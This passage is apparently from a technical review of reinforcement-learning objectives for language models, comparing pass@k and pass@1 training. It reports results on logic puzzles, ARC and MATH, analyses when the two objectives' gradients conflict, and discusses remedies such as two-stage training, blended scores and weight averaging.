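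Their first version split the attempts into separate groups, and their second drew overlapping groups at random. The final version uses a formula that covers every possible group. If R is the standard pass@k estimate from n attempts with c correct, and σ = √(R(1 − R)), the scores are

- correct attempt: (1 − R) / σ
- wrong attempt: (1 − R − C(n − c − 1, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)) / σ.

With two correct attempts out of eight and k = 4, R is 0.786. A correct attempt gets +0.52 and a wrong one −0.17, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. With five correct, every group of four contains a success, so the problem has no effect on training, whereas GRPO would still use it. (Dividing by σ means that the update is not exactly the gradient of pass@k, just as GRPO's is not exactly that of pass@1.)

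The table gives results for two Qwen2.5 models on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, and for a small ByteDance model on problems with pictures. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@k, both calculated from eight answers per problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | Seed1.5-VL-Small, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7%, 10.1% | 10.9%, 21.6% | 62.9%, 76.4% |
| For pass@1 | 12.9%, 21.3% | 45.2%, 56.0% | 63.7%, 78.9% |
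| For pass@k | 17.9%, 29.8% | 44.5%, 57.4% | 63.0%, 80.0% |
| For pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8%, 40.6% | 46.8%, 57.9% | 64.4%, 80.7% |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, training for pass@k beat ordinary training on both scores. For the other two models, it raised pass@k by a little over a point and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. This fits the ARC result. Training for pass@k seems to help both scores when ordinary training stalls, and to raise pass@k but lower accuracy when ordinary training works well.

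Chen, Qin and colleagues also used mazes and puzzles to test two simpler explanations for the benefit. Giving positive rewards to a random 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers made both scores worse, so the benefit doesn't come simply from rewarding mistakes. Adding a bonus for randomness to ordinary training didn't give the same benefit either, and a large bonus made training collapse.

A larger k slowed learning because the scores were smaller. Raising the learning rate fixed this, and training with k = 8 overtook training with k = 4.

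### Is pass@k a bad objective?

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but should not be the target of training. On any one problem, its gradient is the pass@1 gradient times a positive weight, so it gives the model no new direction to search in. The training signal also vanishes when p, the probability that a single attempt is correct, is close to 0 or 1. Near 0, the model samples no correct answers, so the estimated gradient is zero however large the weight is. Near 1, the weight itself approaches zero.

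Yu also considers solutions the model has not yet found. If a second correct method has probability below ε, then k attempts find it with probability at most about kε. Meanwhile, training keeps reinforcing the first method, until k attempts are hardly better than one.

Neither pass@k training nor ordinary RLVR learns anything from a very hard problem when every attempt in the group fails. That is a reason to add something else, such as worked solutions to the hardest problems, rather than to prefer pass@1. Extra sampling is also a weak objection, because GRPO already draws several attempts per problem and the methods above only reward them differently.

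Training Gemma 2 9B for k = 8 found solutions to seven times as many ARC training puzzles, which counts against the claim that pass@k cannot help exploration. Yu analyses one problem at a time, but a model uses the same parameters for all problems, so learning from one rare success can make success on other problems more likely. Training that focuses less on already solved problems is also less likely to narrow the model's answers. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that wrong answers to mazes stayed more varied under pass@k training.

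The objection is stronger when the verifier is unreliable. A lone success on a hard problem gets the largest reward, and it is also the most likely to be a false positive. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in training without an answer key, where the model's most common answer counted as correct. That answer was often wrong on problems where the attempts disagreed. Using the pass@k formulas in this setting only partly prevented pass@k from collapsing.

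### How hard problems can pull against the rest

Yu's statement that the gradients of pass@1 and pass@k have the same direction is true of a single problem but not of a whole test. Barakat and colleagues show that the two gradients, averaged over problems, can point in opposing directions, so a step that raises pass@k lowers pass@1.

Each problem has an agreement score, a, the dot product of its own gradient with the gradient of pass@1. If a is positive, a small step that helps this problem also raises average accuracy. If it is negative, the step harms other problems by more than it helps this one. Writing w for the weight k(1 − p)^(k−1), the dot product of the two overall gradients is

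average of w·a = (average of w) · |gradient of pass@1|² + cov(w, a).

The covariance, cov(w, a), is negative when the problems with large weights tend to have low agreement scores. The gradients conflict if and only if

cov(w, a) < −(average of w) · |gradient of pass@1|².

So hard problems cause a conflict between the two objectives only if training on them worsens performance on the other problems enough to outweigh what the objectives have in common.

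Barakat and colleagues give an example with a tiny model that has two parameters and chooses between two answers. Two problems look almost the same to it but have opposite answers. The model favours the answer that is right for the first problem. With k = 10, the first problem has a weight of 0.0000002 and the second a weight of 3.88. One fairly large step along the pass@10 gradient has this effect:

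| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| p, easy problem | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| p, hard problem | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| pass@1 | 48% | 46% |
| pass@10 | 83% | 95% |

The agreement scores are about +0.0021 for the easy problem and −0.0013 for the hard one. Their unweighted average is positive, as it must be, but their weighted average is −0.0026. The covariance is −0.0033, well below the condition's threshold of −0.0007.

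A larger k makes a conflict between the pass@k and pass@1 gradients more likely if the problems whose updates lower average pass@1 are also the harder ones. A problem with p = 0.1 has 1.8 times the weight of one with p = 0.5 when k = 2, 61 times when k = 8 and about 6,700 times when k = 16. If no problem's update lowers the success rate on another, the gradients cannot conflict at any k.

To look for this conflict in real models, they measured gradients for two distilled DeepSeek reasoning models on MATH. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they used 86 problems with p below 0.10 and 464 with p above 0.85. The average agreement score was +0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with pass@k weights. Leaving out medium-difficulty problems makes a conflict easier to find, so the result shows that the mechanism exists but not how often it matters.

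Their programming results are weaker evidence. On HumanEval, 5.6% of pairs of problems had conflicting gradients, but the five pairs with the strongest conflict contained only problems that the model solved at least two thirds of the time. In two of these pairs, it solved both problems on every attempt. A problem with p = 1 has no gradient, since p cannot rise further, so those measurements are probably mostly noise.

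The best evidence is a training run, repeated five times, in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct was trained for pass@8 and tested on all of MATH-500. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
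| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

In this experiment, average accuracy fell below its starting level, and the drop was larger than the gain in pass@8. The gradients began to conflict early, which supports the explanation. However, the experiment covers only one small model and one value of k. It also has no matching run trained for pass@1, and such a run might also have lost some accuracy in this setup.

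### Getting both scores

One remedy is to train for a large k first, then for a small one. The early stage makes rare solutions more common, and the later stage makes the model use them reliably. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then with k = 1. Pass@k was higher for every k above 1, with no loss of pass@1.

The two-stage runs by Chen, Qin and colleagues, in the last row of their table above, had the best scores in all three columns. For the larger Qwen model, the gain over ordinary training was under 2 points on each score. For the smaller one, it was about 18 points on pass@1, but much of this came from cryptographic puzzles, where pass@1 was 1.2% after ordinary training, 14.0% after training for pass@k, and 96.9% after both stages. The larger model reached 95.8% on these puzzles with ordinary training alone, so the first stage seems to have helped the smaller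 model past an obstacle that the larger one never faced. The second stage also added training, which may explain part of the lead.

Blending the two objectives avoids having to choose when to switch. With c correct attempts out of n, Chen, Qin and colleagues score each attempt as

(c/n) · (pass@k score) + (1 − c/n) · (pass@1 score).

Surprisingly, the blend uses mostly the pass@1 score on hard problems. That score is larger there, so the model learns faster from a rare success. On easy problems the blend uses mostly the pass@k score, which is close to zero, so the model stops training on what it can already do. On the logic puzzles, the blend beat plain pass@k training on both pass@1 and pass@k.

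They also tried choosing a formula for each problem, using the pass@1 formula for the half of the problems with the most random answers and the pass@k formula for the other half. This beat both ordinary training and pass@k training. Putting even more weight on the hardest problems raised pass@k faster at first but slowed the improvement in pass@1.

Weight averaging needs no new objective. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) starts from the familiar pattern in fine-tuning, where an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) has the better pass@k and a late one the better pass@1. It builds a new model by averaging each parameter across the two:

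new parameter = (1 − δ) · early + δ · late,

with δ between 0 and 1. For some values of δ, the new model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than either.

For fine-tuning, weight averaging is the obvious method to try first, since it needs only some storage and a few evaluations on problems outside the final test to choose δ. For reinforcement learning, the two-stage schedule has the best evidence. The pass@1 stage can make the model's answers less varied again if it runs too long, so it makes sense to track pass@k and stop when it starts to fall. Alternatives include anchoring and boundary gating, which change how ordinary RLVR treats hard and already solved problems. Barakat and colleagues suggest limiting the largest weights, or giving less weight to problems that conflict with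 the rest, but have not tested either.

### When is the trade-off forced?

Some of the trade-off comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and no training method can remove that part without filling some of those gaps. In the earlier example, the model narrows every problem to two answers, and the more plausible one is right 60% of the time. Without more knowledge, training can only change how often the model gives that answer.

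| How often it gives the more plausible answer | pass@1 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 56% | 72% |
| 60% | 52% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

Between the first row and the third, raising one score lowers the other. Below 60%, both scores fall, so a model in that range would be badly trained. The trade-off also depends on the attempts being independent. A model that was told it was on its second attempt could give the answer it had not yet tried, and would score 60% with one attempt and 100% with two.

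A conflict between gradients is weaker evidence of a forced trade-off, because it describes only the next small step from the model's current parameters. In the two-problem example, the model is too simple to tell the problems apart reliably. A larger model might learn the difference and solve both. Even in the same model, a different order of training might avoid the conflict.

If another training run from the same starting model improves both pass@1 and pass@k, ordinary training had not reached a limit where raising one score must lower the other. This happened on the ARC puzzles and for the 7-billion-parameter model on Enigmata, where ordinary training was far from any such limit. It is harder to tell whether the losses of 1.5 to 4 points on MATH and HumanEval reflect a limit. Where Walder and Karkhanis tried lowering k late in training, they avoided the loss of pass@1, which suggests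 that at least part of the loss came from the training method.
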